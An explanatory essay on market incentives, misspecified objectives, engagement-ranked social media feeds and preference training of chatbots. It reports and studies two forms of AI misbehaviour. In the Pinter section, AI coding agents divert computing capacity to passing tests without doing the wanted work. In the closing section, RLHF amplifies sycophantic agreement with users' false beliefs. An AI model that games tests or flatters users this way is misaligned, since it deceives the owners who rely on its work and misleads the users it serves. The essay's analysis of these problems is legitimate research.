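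Market pressure can do a lot of good even when it is incomplete. If a company bears half the harm it causes, society gets three quarters of the way from 5 to 9, because the company first drops the features that do the most harm per dollar of profit. Critics of the market therefore have to show that companies escape the consequences of most of the harm they cause, not just some of it.

Subscribers can put pressure on a company by leaving, and a bad reputation can discourage others from subscribing. Korinek and Balwit add that employees and shareholders sometimes push companies to stop doing things they consider unethical.

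Business customers may be the most effective, because they buy in bulk and have their own reputations to protect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to pay for a safer chatbot.

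In the model, an agency's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety-training data and *a*, *b* and *β* are constants. More data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with lower accident costs can take business from its rivals, and it profits from that switch even though the industry as a whole does not.

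The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. It bears none of the accident costs directly, but it still earns something from safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model. It may invest too little because the higher fees don't reflect the full value of its investment. This resembles a company in the table with a share *s* between 0 and 1.

Tsoy's model is a good argument that markets can reduce ordinary errors, the only problem it is meant to cover. It assumes that extra safety training never makes the chatbot less useful, so the agencies and their customers want the same thing. Retention features are different because weakening them costs the company money. The model also counts harm only when it damages an agency's reputation or leads to a regulator's penalty. If the chatbot kept travellers browsing until three in the morning, the agency would not record an accident,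 so the model would not count the harm.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe four ways markets could price AI risk: insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Insurers could likewise charge AI companies more for weak safeguards. Business customers already have some bargaining power, since AI providers have offered them unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to keep sales up.

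However, an insurer generally prices losses that its policyholder would otherwise have to pay. If nobody can make the chatbot company pay for a user's lost sleep, a liability policy has nothing to cover and the premium doesn't change. The formula that Tomei and colleagues use to value an AI investment has a similar limit. It takes the expected financial return and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

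risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how much returns vary, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Tomei and colleagues note that the expected return is private, so it leaves out externalities unless someone adds them. They want companies to publish standardised information about their systems so that buyers, insurers and investors can act on it, but they don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

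### Harm that customers do not see or do not bear

Customers can punish a company only for harm they know about and have reason to care about. Even then, the company may give little weight to punishment that is years away.

Delay is one reason the two designs can differ. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year treats a loss seven years away as about half as large as the same loss today. Users discount the future too, often more steeply. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites research on self-control in which people choose immediate rewards over what they want on reflection. For example, a user may enjoy a conversation tonight but regret a year of such conversations.

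Other harm stays hidden because nobody traces it to the product. A user who has become lonelier may blame a new job, perhaps correctly. The company could compare users given stronger and weaker versions of a feature, but Korinek and Balwit point out that the operator of a system may not have enough incentive to find out what harm it does.

Finally, some of the harm falls on people who are not customers. The friends in the example have no subscription to cancel, so the company loses money only if paying customers act on their complaints.

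These gaps compound. Suppose half the harm falls on customers, they recognise half of that, and the delay halves the weight the company gives it. The share *s* is then ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth. The company chooses x = 4.75 and society gets about 5.9, not much more than the 5 it gets with no market pressure.

If a company can hide the harm its product does, strong pressure on its own may produce secrecy before it produces a better product. Suppose customers would make the company bear all of the harm they knew about. At x = 5, it would make 25 and lose 20, leaving 5. Redesigning the product to x = 3 would raise that to 9, a gain of 4. Keeping the old design and concealing the harm completely would raise it to 25, a gain of 20. Korinek and Balwit suggest AI impact assessments, modelled on the environmental assessments that government agencies carry out before building a highway or airport.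 Such an assessment would help most if the company couldn't choose what went into it.

There is also evidence that customers sometimes reward the harmful design. Kazeev and Phan, who want developers to put accuracy and honesty ahead of popularity, concede that consumers have kept engagement-driven media in business despite its documented harms. They reply that AI companies treat sycophancy as a defect even though preference training encourages it, so behavior that wins approval in training does not necessarily sell. This reply is partly convincing, since flattery can make a product worse at its job and paying customers may notice. It applies less to features that harm users without making the product seem worse.

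### Objectives that leave something out

The company's accounts don't include the harm in the example. A mathematical result by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell shows how much damage such an omission can do when a system relentlessly optimizes its objective.

For example, a recommendation system might have 10 units of screen space to divide between *a*, material that gets clicks, and *b*, material that leaves people better informed. People value the result at √a + √b, so they want some of each. An even split is worth √5 + √5, or 4.47. But the system can measure only clicks, so it ends up giving all 10 units to *a*, which is worth √10, or 3.16.

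The result may get better before it gets worse. If the system starts with 2 units of *a* and 8 of *b*, the value is 4.24. Moving units from *b* to *a* to get more clicks raises the value to 4.47 at an even split, and anyone who checks at that point will conclude that the system works. After that the value falls. Moving the final unit adds only 0.16 to the measured part and removes 1.00 from the unmeasured part.

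The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is a general version of this. A person cares about some number of attributes of the world, *L*, but gives the system an objective that covers only some of them. The theorem assumes the following:

- The person prefers more of every attribute, and producing more of any attribute uses up limited resources.
- The system keeps going until its own objective is as high as it can get.
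- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. Formally, the set of possible states that are worth at least *u* to the person is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every value of *u*.
- At least one of the omitted attributes can fall very low.

If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the system will eventually reduce the person's well-being to any given level, however low, or below it. This holds whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever method the system uses to pursue it, because the system can cut any omitted attribute that is above its minimum and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. In their simulation, the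 system optimises only two of the four, and total value rises at first and then falls, whichever two they choose.

The last assumption limits how far the theorem applies to ordinary products. In the screen-space example, *b* can't go below zero, so the value can fall no lower than 3.16, which is a real loss but not a catastrophe. The theorem is more worrying when the omitted attribute can fall much further, as a person's mental health can. The retention features are also a milder case, because the company stops at x = 5, where stronger features would no longer increase its profit.

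The theorem also assumes that the system can reduce an omitted attribute without lowering a measured one. This assumption fails if unhappy users cancel their subscriptions. Revenue then falls along with well-being, so the objective indirectly includes well-being. This is the market pressure described in the previous section. The theorem therefore applies best where that pressure is weakest, when the person harmed has no effect on the numbers the system is designed to raise.

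Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything its objective omits, which is difficult without a full list of what it omits. The other is to keep revising the objective. In the screen-space example, an owner could let the system pursue clicks while *a* is below 5 and change the objective when *a* reaches 5. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If it can waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

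The second remedy also needs an owner who wants to revise the objective, and a company may not want to if the harm costs it nothing.

### When AI agents divert resources from their owners

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, uses "misalignment" for a different problem. In his model, AI agents divert computing power that their owners meant for productive work, which first harms the company that owns the agent. A chatbot that keeps lonely users talking, as its company intended, is aligned in this sense.

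Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and his paper is dated 25 November. He imagines an economy of software firms whose coding agents can either write useful software or put effort into passing tests without delivering what the firm wanted. Each agent has an amount of computing capacity, A, and diverts *b* of it to the tests. It chooses *b* to maximise:

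m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π is the firm's profit from the useful work, and f(b) is the agent's reward for its test score. X is the total that all agents divert, and m(X) is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits them all.

Prices restrain the agents indirectly, through wages. If agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable. Since each agent gives some weight to its firm's profit, it then has less to gain from diverting more. This happens even if no customer notices anything and no owner catches the agent.

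Shared risk weakens this restraint. The model assumes that diversion makes a disaster affecting all firms more likely, for example because an agent's unauthorised actions spread to other firms' systems. Such a disaster destroys part of every firm's income but does not change the agents' test scores. As the disaster becomes more likely, useful work becomes less valuable to an agent relative to a good score, so the agent diverts more, which raises the risk further.

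The two forces can produce very different outcomes from the same starting point. In one illustrative example, agents might divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, and each level is consistent with what the agents expect of one another. The middle level is unstable because a small error in expectations grows. The example is extreme, since it assumes that a disaster destroys 99% of output.

The model also contains an externality much like the one in the opening example. A firm that installs more AI capacity slightly raises the risk for every other firm, but it treats the overall risk as given. In an economy with a single industry, firms can therefore install too much capacity. In one illustration, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best.

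But a charge on capacity is harder to set correctly than the charge on retention features. Pinter gives an example with two industries, where agents divert 61% of their capacity in the first and 0.25% in the second. If the second industry expands, the first industry's product becomes scarcer and more valuable, so that industry's agents return to useful work. A small charge therefore makes people better off if it applies only to the first industry, but worse off if it applies only to the second. Charging both at the same rate helps, because the gain from the first outweighs the loss from the second.

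Pinter doesn't measure how much capacity real agents divert. To get plausible numbers, he asked four AI models to assess a hypothetical population of software firms, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the annual chance of a common disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. At those levels, shared risk adds very little to diversion. But as he says, the low diversion mostly reflects the AI models' assumptions, and two of the 36 scenarios they supplied give disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

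The model is useful here mainly because it shows what kind of misbehaviour prices can restrain. Diverting computing power costs money, which affects the agent by lowering its firm's profit. The harm from retention features doesn't lower the company's profit unless customers or a government make it do so.

### Is the whole economic system to blame?

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that if an economy isn't aligned with human well-being, the AI developed within it is unlikely to be either. They therefore think that fixing one company or product doesn't address the underlying problem. They write from the perspective of post-growth economics, which holds that wealthy countries should stop treating growth in gross domestic product as a goal. They want AI to serve human needs within environmental limits. Their proposals include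 resource caps, taxes on environmental damage, and turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned, not-for-profit organisations.

The opening example shows that profit-seeking doesn't make the harm inevitable. The government's charge changes which design is most profitable, so the company chooses the best design for society even though it seeks profit just as much as before. O'Neill and colleagues recommend the same type of tax for AI's environmental harm.

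Removing the profit motive also doesn't guarantee a better result. Suppose a charity runs the chatbot, measures its success by hours of conversation, and only has to cover its costs. If stronger features always mean more conversation, it will raise x until profit reaches zero, at x = 10. Harm is then 40, twice the level under the profit-seeking company. A public body can also overlook the people it harms, even if it earns nothing from them. O'Neill and colleagues do say their not-for-profit laboratories should have a social purpose, but then much of the benefit comes from that purpose and from whoever enforces it.

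They also propose *satisficing*, which means aiming for enough of several things instead of the maximum of one. Suppose the company in the example decides that a profit of 21 is enough. Any x from 3 to 7 meets that target, so accepting less profit could either reduce the harm or increase it. O'Neill and colleagues avoid this by requiring several thresholds at once. If the company must also keep harm to 12 or less, only x = 3 meets both thresholds. But someone has to measure the harm and set its limit, the same difficulty a regulator faces when setting a charge. A list of thresholds can also leave something out, just as an objective can.

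The wider economy influences an AI model only through its developer's choices, such as training it to predict text or to please raters. O'Neill and colleagues' argument is therefore weak where it claims that developing AGI in an economy whose goal is endless growth would mean training the AI to pursue growth. An economy's goal is not itself a training objective, so anyone making this claim has to show how the goal affects the developer's choices in each case.

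The paper also doesn't compare AI developed under different economic systems. Its data cover topics such as how fast AI is advancing and whether the jobs most exposed to automation are satisfying. It cites research suggesting that not-for-profit and democratically owned companies are more likely to meet people's real needs, but that research doesn't cover AI developers. A fairer test would compare developers with different owners under the same rules, or the same developers before and after a rule changed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* attributes many society-wide risks to competition, institutional responses and feedback between people and machines, and at least some of these would exist even in an economy that had given up on growth.

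O'Neill and colleagues are more convincing when they object that markets respond to what people can pay for, and that advertising shapes what people want. The opening example counts every dollar of profit as a benefit to society. If users pay partly because the features have made it hard to stop, some of the 25 in profit is not a benefit, and the best level of x for society is below 3.

They also ask why societies so often fail to use remedies they already have. They compare this to climate change, where they blame misinformation and vested interests more than a lack of technology. A charge may be a good answer to the economic problem, but the companies that would pay it have the most reason to oppose it. As a rough illustration, the company in the example would be $16 million a year better off if it stopped the charge from becoming law. The charge would spare other people $8 million of harm,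 but that harm is spread across many users and their friends, few of whom would lose enough to justify hiring a lobbyist. Competition between developers can make voluntary restraint even harder.

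## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

The figure for the chatbot company's harm in the previous section was invented. Social media companies face a similar choice between profit and other people's interests, and researchers have run large experiments to find out what their feeds do.

Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from selling its users' attention to advertisers, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Users spent most of their time on Facebook in the News Feed, a personalised stream of posts from friends, groups and publishers. The company can sell more advertising when the feed keeps people longer or brings them back more often.

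### How a feed chooses what comes first

Nobody has time to read every available post, so the company's software ranks them. A model first predicts what a particular user will do with each post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting, watching an embedded video and staying on the post for at least two minutes.

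The software then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. A very simple version, with invented weights, might be:

score = P(like) + 10 × P(comment) + 2 × expected minutes of viewing

These three invented posts compete for the top of one user's feed. The last column is the share of readers who would say afterwards that they were glad to have seen the post.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Minutes | Score | Glad they saw it |
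|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger insults the supporters of a political party | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 3.05 | 25% |
| A guide to mending a bicycle puncture | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.20 | 70% |
| A friend's wedding photos | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 80% |

The feed ranks the insult first, although three quarters of its readers would rather not have seen it. Most of its score comes from people who stop to read the argument in the replies, and from the few who join in. The wedding photos rank last because most people who like them press a button and move on.

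This can happen even if nobody at the company likes insults. Engineers can A/B test a higher weight for comments and keep it if it makes users spend more time on the site or return more often. The higher weight will meet that test if people who comment come back to see the replies.

Other weights would produce a different feed. If a comment counted for 1 instead of 10, the puncture guide would outrank the insult, 2.11 to 1.97. If the company kept the original weights but added 4 times the probability that the reader is glad, the insult would drop to last place. The company records everyone's clicks, but it learns who is glad only from people who answer surveys or press a button such as "do not recommend". Milli and colleagues say that companies rarely have this information, so engagement is still the main target.

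### Why people scroll for longer than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how a feed can waste people's time even if its owner wants only to make them happy. They give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away, but a host who looks only at how much was eaten will refill the bowl in both cases.

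In their model, each user has a considered side and an impulsive side. The considered side decides whether to open the app. It gets an average value of *v* from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it wants another with probability *q*. For every post, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The impulsive side only reacts to posts, and with probability *p* its reaction makes the user go straight on to the next one, whether or not the considered side wants to stop.

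A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the considered side has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) posts on average, each with a net value of v − W. After that, the user would like to leave but keeps scrolling until a post fails to appeal to the impulsive side. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of them costs W and brings no benefit. Adding the phases together gives:

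session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the considered side never opens the app. Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that the user wants to see five posts on average:

| Pull of each post (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
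| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

If a company gradually makes its posts harder to resist, sessions double in length while the user's benefit falls from 5 to zero. If it goes any further, the user quits. This baffles the company, because engagement was rising steadily until the user left. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

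Better posts also lengthen sessions. If p stays at zero and q rises to 0.875, the user views eight posts and gains 8. In the table, a user with p at 0.75 also views eight posts but gains only 2. The company cannot distinguish these two users by session length.

A post can be hard to resist and still be good for people, so pursuing engagement can benefit the user up to a point. Suppose more compelling posts are also more valuable, so v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit then grows until p is about 0.55 and shrinks after that, but sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.9, where the benefit is again zero.

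The model assumes a well-meaning company, so it can't show that the profit motive causes the problem. It does show that the problem can arise despite good intentions if the company misreads its data. The threat of losing customers also protects users less than one might expect, because users in the table stay until the app no longer benefits them.

The model doesn't include data on how many real sessions go this way. It also assumes that users correctly predict how much benefit they'll get before they open the app, and it treats the considered side as the real person. That is debatable, since someone who intends to read only serious news may be right to enjoy the jokes. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that companies use whatever other information they have, even a small amount, to learn which of their content is like crisps and which is like salad. The answer also affects other design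 choices, such as whether to use autoplay, which does more harm when the content is like crisps.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. In January 2018, the company announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz found from internal documents that the company was also motivated by a fear that users who interacted less might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, and an employee connected them in a training video by saying that people "will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

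The company had a little over a month to choose the weights. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz based on some of the same documents, describes how the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and combined their answers with data from its own experiments. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare with no added text earned 5, and a comment, message or reshare of more than a few words earned 30. The company then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

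A long comment from a stranger therefore earned 9 points even if it was abusive. The survey had also found that many users cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with an added sentence could earn as many points as a long comment.

The change did much of what the company wanted. The fall in comments slowed and more people used Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 internal note according to which time in the News Feed rose. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But when the company surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

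Publishers and politicians noticed which posts the new formula promoted. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading widely while his company's articles on self-care and animals struggled. He had a commercial interest, but in November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and websites. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change, though the party had a reason to blame the algorithm for its own negativity.

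Facebook's data scientists proposed reducing the boost that the formula gave to posts likely to be passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that doing this for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her memo, he was willing to test the idea but wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, as the company measured them. Elsewhere in the formula, Facebook had already cut the value of an "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 it told employees that the value would soon be zero.

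In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the *Journal* of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to Facebook's leaders and employees. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the newspaper that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Stone had a point, because between 1996 and 2012 American polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

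Nothing in the documents suggests that anyone at Facebook wanted angrier politics, so if there was harm, it fits endogenous value misalignment. The memo about the meeting with Zuckerberg is the strongest evidence, because it describes a known problem, an available fix and a business measure that determined whether Facebook would use the fix. The documents can't establish how much angrier the change made Facebook's users, because the political parties' complaints are about what the parties posted and the researcher's analysis is about what people clicked on.

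### What engagement ranking puts in front of people

Critics of engagement ranking often treat three separate claims as one: that it changes what people see, that it makes users worse off by their own account, and that it damages politics or mental health. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people could see angrier posts without minding them, or dislike their feeds without becoming more hostile.

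The evidence for the first claim is strong. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The participants rated all the posts in random order, without being told which set each came from.

Milli and colleagues give the differences in *standard deviations*, which measure how widely ratings vary. In a bell-shaped distribution, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations moves a rating from the middle to about the 69th percentile. The posts that Twitter selected expressed more anger (by 0.47), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. A language model that rated the same posts produced similar results.

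*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between the chronological and algorithmic feeds on the same platform after Elon Musk had bought it and renamed it X. The study compared about 270,000 posts from each feed. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one. Political activists supplied more of the algorithmic feed (27%, compared with 21.5% of the chronological feed), as did entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%). Conservative posts gained more from the algorithm than liberal ones.

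However, switching to a chronological feed can reduce one kind of undesirable content while increasing another. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. On Facebook, this cut uncivil content by 43% but increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Whether engagement ranking makes a feed worse depends on the platform, the kind of content being considered, and what would replace the ranking.

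### What users say about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. Overall, participants slightly preferred the posts Twitter selected, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological set, by 0.18 standard deviations. Readers of the engagement feed felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier.

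The survey is weak evidence that engagement ranking makes users worse off by their own account, and most of that evidence concerns politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking, yet the survey found that users liked its choices only very slightly more. That is a small benefit for the extra time, but it is still a benefit, and a fair summary is that users were roughly indifferent between the two feeds.

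The survey has several limits. It captured one moment, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and people do not normally stop to answer questions about every post. The chronological feed also only partly reflects users' own choices, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

Ranking posts by what people say they want also has a drawback, because it can leave them with a poor view of those they disagree with. Milli and colleagues reordered about twenty posts for each participant, putting the ones that person wanted first. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents stayed about as common as before. The experiment used too few posts to show what a company could do with millions, and a variant that broke ties in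 favour of less hostile posts avoided much of the problem.

### Effects on politics

The claim about politics is the hardest to test, because opinions change slowly and people get their news from many places. Most of the experiments measure *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

The Meta studies found no significant effect on polarisation. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment with chronological feeds. It involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not change significantly. In a second team's experiment, 23,377 Facebook users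 saw about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. Removing reshared posts had no significant effect on polarisation either, but it left people knowing less about the news.

These large, careful studies are good evidence against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking makes a big difference to individuals. They can't rule out small effects, since the chronological-feed experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 0.03 standard deviations or more. They also changed only some users' feeds, while politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else's. If engagement ranking does harm by rewarding the angry posts that the Polish party described, this design would mostly miss it. Meta made dozens of emergency changes to its ordinary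 feed around the election, so the comparison group wasn't seeing the usual ranking.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest another explanation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Switching it on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, users whose algorithm was switched on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect.

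The reason may be that people keep following accounts the algorithm led them to. Users who switched it on began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off, as Meta's did, could therefore miss its earlier influence. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because users who had originally chosen the chronological feed may react differently from others. Only about 1,200 participants had chosen it.

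Neither switch changed affective polarisation. It is also unclear whether engagement ranking itself caused the shift in opinion. X's owner could favour certain content for reasons other than engagement, and Gauthier and colleagues say that their results depend on the owner's preferences. A move towards conservative views isn't harmful in itself, but people of any party might object to a company's ranking formula shifting their opinions without their noticing.

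*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that changed the content of feeds more directly. In summer 2024, the researchers used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that contained at least four. After three days with unaltered feeds, over the next week one group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more than its own control group.

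People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more of them felt 2.48 degrees colder. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This shows that hostile posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, at least for a short time, but not that engagement ranking is responsible for those posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but the flagged ones got no more than moderate political posts. This seems to conflict with the Twitter survey by Milli and colleagues, in which engagement ranking did favour hostility. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect they found to about three years of growth in American polarisation,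 but they measured it the day after a one-week experiment, and it may not last.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. For six months around the 2024 US election, they used five alternative rankings to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. One, for instance, favoured constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Together, the five reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. The two rankings described here had the largest effects, with reductions of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations.

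These effects are very small, though the experiment probably understates what a company could achieve. It couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it gave politicians and publishers no reason to post anything different. But Stray and colleagues found significant changes in only three of the ten main outcomes they tested, and none in support for political violence or empathy for the other side. The overall reduction in polarisation is small enough that the Meta experiment could easily have missed it, so the two results do not really conflict.

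The effect on business was also small. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. Piccardi and colleagues had found no measurable change in engagement either. If this holds more widely, the most profitable feed and a less divisive one may differ less than critics and companies tend to assume, and some companies could improve their feeds at little or no cost. But a company with billions of users may still care about losing a third of a minute a day.

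Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly under the ranking that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Some alternatives may avoid this drawback. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a 2026 experiment on the social network Bluesky, reportedly corrected people's beliefs about social norms without making the platform less enjoyable.

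### Effects on mental health

None of these experiments shows that engagement ranking damages mental health. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being from switching the algorithm on or off, and Stray and colleagues found none from six months of alternative rankings. Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 5 points less angry and nearly 4 points less sad, on a 100-point scale, while using the feed, but these differences didn't show up in a survey after the experiment.

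All three teams compared one feed with another. Other experiments get people to stop using social media altogether, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite some in which the people who stopped were no less happy and in some cases happier. That fits their model, in which a long session can be worth almost nothing, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from ranking rather than from notifications, advertisements or lost time.

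The feed experiments also studied adults, so they provide little evidence about teenagers. Because they reported averages, they could miss serious harm to a small share of users. If a feed lowered the well-being of 1 user in 100 by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, which is too little for these studies to detect. A court considers harm to a particular plaintiff, which is one reason why the 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube doesn't contradict the experiments.

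## Chatbots trained on what users approve of

A chatbot writes its own answers, whereas a social media feed ranks what other people have written. When a company trains a chatbot on people's reactions, those reactions can change the content of its answers, including whether it tells users they are wrong.

### How ratings change a model's answers

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In preference training, it next writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. People can't judge every answer this way, so developers use their choices to build a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score. A common formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

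P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 0.2 higher than the other wins about 55% of the time.

The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training.) If the training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

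old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a user says that antibiotics will cure her cold. Before preference training, the chatbot agrees with her 20% of the time and corrects her the other 80%. Raters slightly favor agreement, choosing the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, so it scores 0.2 higher than the correction. The odds of agreement start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^(0.2β). The last column of the table shows the results if raters instead choose the agreeing answer in 45% of comparisons.

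| Strength of training (β) | Chatbot agrees, if raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Chatbot agrees, if raters choose agreement 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 40% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | Under 1% |

These figures are invented, but they show how a barely visible bias in the ratings can dominate the chatbot's behaviour. They also show that preference training can make a model more truthful. If the chatbot had agreed only 1% of the time before training, it would agree 7% of the time at β = 10, so training shifts a model less when it starts out confident in the correct answer.

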